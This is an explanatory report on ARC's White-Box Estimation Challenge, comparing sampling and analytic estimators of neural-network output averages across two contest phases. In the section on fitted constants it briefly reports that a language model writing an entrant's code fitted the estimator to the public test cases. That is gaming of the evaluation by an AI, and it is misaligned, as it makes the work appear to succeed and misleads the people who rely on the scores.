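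AIcrowd scores the estimates by their mean squared error, multiplied by the share of the computing budget the algorithm used. Lower scores are better, but using less than 10% of the budget doesn't reduce the score further. According to AIcrowd's *ground truth*, the reference answers are averages over a billion runs per network. AIcrowd uses these averages only to grade the estimates, so an entry can still be fully mechanistic.

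The contest had a warm-up round with 8 layers, followed by two phases. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) give the settings for these phases.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Units per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Weights | 2.1 million | 16.8 million |
| Operations allowed per network | 2.72 × 10^11 | 2.2 × 10^12 |
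| Ordinary runs this would pay for | about 65,000 | about 65,000 |
| Prizes for the best scores | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Prize for an algorithmic contribution | $10,000 | $20,000 |

The number of runs follows from the other rows, because one run takes about two operations per weight.

The score prizes accept any method, including pure sampling and hybrids. ARC wants whichever algorithm works best, but strongly expects the best possible ones to avoid black-box sampling entirely. The algorithmic prize reflects this expectation. Under its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC judges a method by how much it improves ARC's understanding of estimation from the weights. ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, fine-tuned constants, performance optimisation and opaque code optimised by language models. A clever sampling method can still qualify if it relies on an interesting fact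 about the network's structure.

AIcrowd bases the prizes on networks that entrants have never seen, and was due to announce the winners on 15 November 2026. A limited search found no final results for either phase, so the evidence below comes from the public leaderboards and entrants' accounts.

### What the leading Phase 1 entries sampled

In the warm-up round, the leading entries appeared to be variants of cumulant propagation with learned corrections. AIcrowd reports that in Phase 1, with 32 layers, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one team's write-up, describes replacing an analytic estimator with a sampler that scored 23 times better.

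*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey of other entrants' published methods, reports that at least four teams independently built the same design. The networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles every output. The average output therefore equals the average input length multiplied by the average output over inputs of length 1 in all directions. A formula gives the average length, which is about 16 for 256 Gaussian numbers. The teams estimated the other factor by running the network on inputs in 66,048 evenly spread directions, arranged in opposite pairs.

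The estimator separates length from direction by deduction, but it extrapolates from 66,048 directions to the average over all of them, with partial support from the network's structure. The chosen directions give exact averages for polynomials up to degree 5, but a ReLU network is not a polynomial, and one entrant found that 10–16% of the output's variance comes from components of degree 7 and above.

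Another entrant, kaileh57, proved that for infinitely wide random networks, no fixed set of that many directions with non-negative weights can improve on this design by more than 0.023%. Yet the design's expected squared error is only a third lower than that of random opposite pairs. A large further gain would have to come from negative weights or from information about the particular network.

Team Puffi added such information with a control variate. It calculated the average activations through layer 9, compared them with the sampled averages there, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This reduced the error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks. By the formula above, an exact control variate would need a correlation of only 0.42 to reduce the error as much. The whole entry had a mean squared error of 1.9 × 10^-7 using about half the budget, while ordinary sampling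 with the full budget has an error of 6.5 × 10^-7. Most of the improvement therefore came from the choice of inputs.

*A technique census of Phase 1* gives measurements that explain why control variates helped so little. The first layer's averages have exact formulas, but its units barely correlate with an output 31 layers later, and controls based on those units made the estimates slightly worse. A control at layer 6 reduced the variance by a factor of 2.4. A perfect control at the second-to-last layer would have reduced it by a factor of 110, but entrants could only approximate the averages that far into the network.

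An error in E[g] goes straight into the answer. If the calculated average is off by b, the expected squared error is

β²b² + (1 − ρ²)·Var f/N,

and more runs shrink only the second term. One entrant, mliston, measured both sides of the trade-off. With nearly exact averages, a control at layer 24 removed 45% of the error, and later layers did better still. With averages calculated by a simple analytic method, later layers did worse.

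Other hybrids sample first and calculate at the end. *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* describes an entry that sampled the first 31 layers and computed the last one analytically, with a correction trained in advance. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that an entry of this design scored 4.98 × 10^-7 after regrading, worse than entries that simply averaged sampled outputs. The analytic last layer introduced a bias and could not recover anything the samples from the first 31 layers had missed.

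None of this explains the top scores on the public leaderboard. By 18 August, a final rescoring had removed the two leading entries, whose errors were too small for any published method to explain. The new leader had an error of 3.6 × 10^-8, about a fifth of Team Puffi's, and its author had not published the method. jamesrahenry thinks the method may weight the directions differently for each network. If so, it sampled the network but used the network's weights to set how much each run counted.

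### What the leading Phase 2 entries computed

AIcrowd made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower expressly to make cumulant propagation more competitive. It worked. The entrant 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, describes an estimator that ranked tenth on 10 September without running the network on any inputs. It calculates means, covariances and third cumulants from layer to layer, and adds an approximation for the fourth. (It uses random numbers to compress matrices that it has already calculated, which extrapolates nothing about how the network behaves on untried inputs.)

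The estimator's mean squared error was 2.1 × 10^-8, using a quarter of the budget, so its score was 5.4 × 10^-9. Pure sampling scored about 1.2 × 10^-6, more than 200 times worse. Part of that gap comes from engineering, which ARC's algorithmic prize discounts. After the last change that noticeably improved the estimator's accuracy, later versions halved its score by using half as much computation for almost the same error. But even with the full budget, sampling's error would be nearly 60 times larger than the estimator's.

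The highest-ranked entries had slightly smaller errors and used less computation. Their methods were also unpublished, and 504aldo admits not knowing how they work.

The change in the networks' shape explains much of the reversal between the phases. jamesrahenry compared a basic analytic method with ordinary sampling at seven depths and five widths, giving both the same amount of computation. Sampling overtook analysis before 24 layers at width 64, but not until at least 48 layers at width 1,024. Phase 1's networks, with 32 layers of 256 units each, were almost exactly at the crossover.

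However, that comparison allowed only about 512 runs at width 256, because the basic analytic method needs no more computation than that. The contest allowed 65,000. Extra runs keep improving a sampled average, but the basic analytic method cannot use extra computation, and the more elaborate analytic methods gained little from it in Phase 1. Sampling could therefore win Phase 1 clearly, even though the two approaches were nearly equal in the smaller comparison.

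Hybrids did poorly in Phase 2 for the opposite reason. The calculated estimate was already so accurate that sampling the remainder would mostly have added noise. 504aldo found that a control variate would have to reduce the sampling variance by a factor of 33 to 300 to be useful, but the best one available reduced it by a factor of only 1.5. Its correlation was 0.58, and at least 0.98 was needed.

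Adding sampling still helped weaker analytic methods. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that added 0.75 times an analytic estimate to 0.25 times a sampled one. If the two errors are independent and the sampled estimate's squared error is three times the analytic one's, these weights are optimal and reduce the analytic estimate's squared error by exactly a quarter. The write-up reports a 24.85% improvement over its baseline, but the entry's score of 3.0 × 10^-7 was about 56 times worse than 504aldo's. Blending also reduces the weight of a rare behaviour by a quarter if the analytic part finds it but the sample misses it.

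Phase 2 is good evidence that analysis can beat sampling by a large margin on wide random networks of moderate depth. It is weaker evidence for ARC's broader expectation, because the organisers chose the network shape to suit analysis after sampling had won Phase 1.

### Constants tuned on other networks

Analytic entries can avoid sampling the network they are estimating and still depend on samples of other networks. In Phase 1, the entrant pscamillo found that covariance propagation overestimated the last layer's averages by about 0.8%. Multiplying every estimate by 0.992 reduced the mean squared error about threefold and matched the accuracy of full third-cumulant propagation with 1/500 of the compute. Another entrant later arrived at 0.993 independently. According to jamesrahenry, nobody has derived the correction factor.

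An estimator that multiplies by 0.992 draws no samples, so it passes Neyman's rough test of avoiding random and pseudorandom sampling. But the constant comes from errors measured on other networks, and using it assumes that the next network's error will resemble theirs. The measured errors change the estimate itself, which is different from using a good record as a reason to trust a calculation. If someone derived 0.992 from how errors build up across 32 random layers, the same multiplication would be mechanistic.

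504aldo lists every fitted number in the Phase 2 estimator. The most important are 16 constants, one per layer, fitted on eight public networks. Calculating the fourth cumulants in full would have used nearly the whole budget. 504aldo noticed that one part of these cumulants was nearly proportional to the covariances, and replaced that part with the covariances times the layer's constant. This roughly halved the error, from 4.2 × 10^-8 to 2.2 × 10^-8, with almost no extra computation. 504aldo says it is an open question why the two are nearly proportional.

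Another team looked for the same pattern in its own estimator and found that the covariances explained 99.8% of the variation in the fourth-cumulant terms at the first layer but only 4.5% at the fifteenth. 504aldo replied that the two teams had measured different parts of the fourth cumulant, and that in the original estimator the fit was above 95% from layer 3 onwards. The constants therefore describe a regularity in one way of organising the calculation, and there is no known reason why they should hold in others.

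Within the contest, it is a mild assumption that such constants carry over to the test networks, which have the same width and depth as the networks used for fitting, and independent Gaussian weights of the same variance. A fitted constant is therefore a sampled estimate of an average over a known distribution of weights, much like a sampled estimate of an integral. The constants also don't need to be very precise, since making all 16 of them 10% larger raised 504aldo's error by only 2.3%. AIcrowd's fresh networks are a fair test of whether the constants carry over.

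However, the fresh networks come from the same distribution, so they cannot show what would happen after training. Training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data, and 0.992 might then be too high or too low. A correction calculated from the weights would at least respond to this change, unlike a fixed constant.

Constants fitted to the test networks are a more serious problem, because they amount to matching. One Phase 1 entrant found that a language model writing their code had fitted the estimator to the public test cases. *Phase 1 final evaluation question* (marius_binner, 2026) points to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. That would be very unlikely unless the entry treated the public networks specially, which is another reason to be cautious about the public rankings.

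Fitting can also replace most of the analysis. The entrant keenanpepper trained a model to match average activations measured on 499,000 other random networks, and the model learned rules for carrying means and second moments from layer to layer. The model does not run the test network on any inputs. Its score was about three times worse than that of ordinary sampling.

Such a predictor might do much better with more training, which makes a similar contest on trained networks hard to design. Once the organisers chose a training procedure for the test networks, entrants could train many more networks in the same way, measure their averages and fit a predictor to the results. A mechanistic method would then have to compete with an estimator that had done most of its sampling before the contest began.
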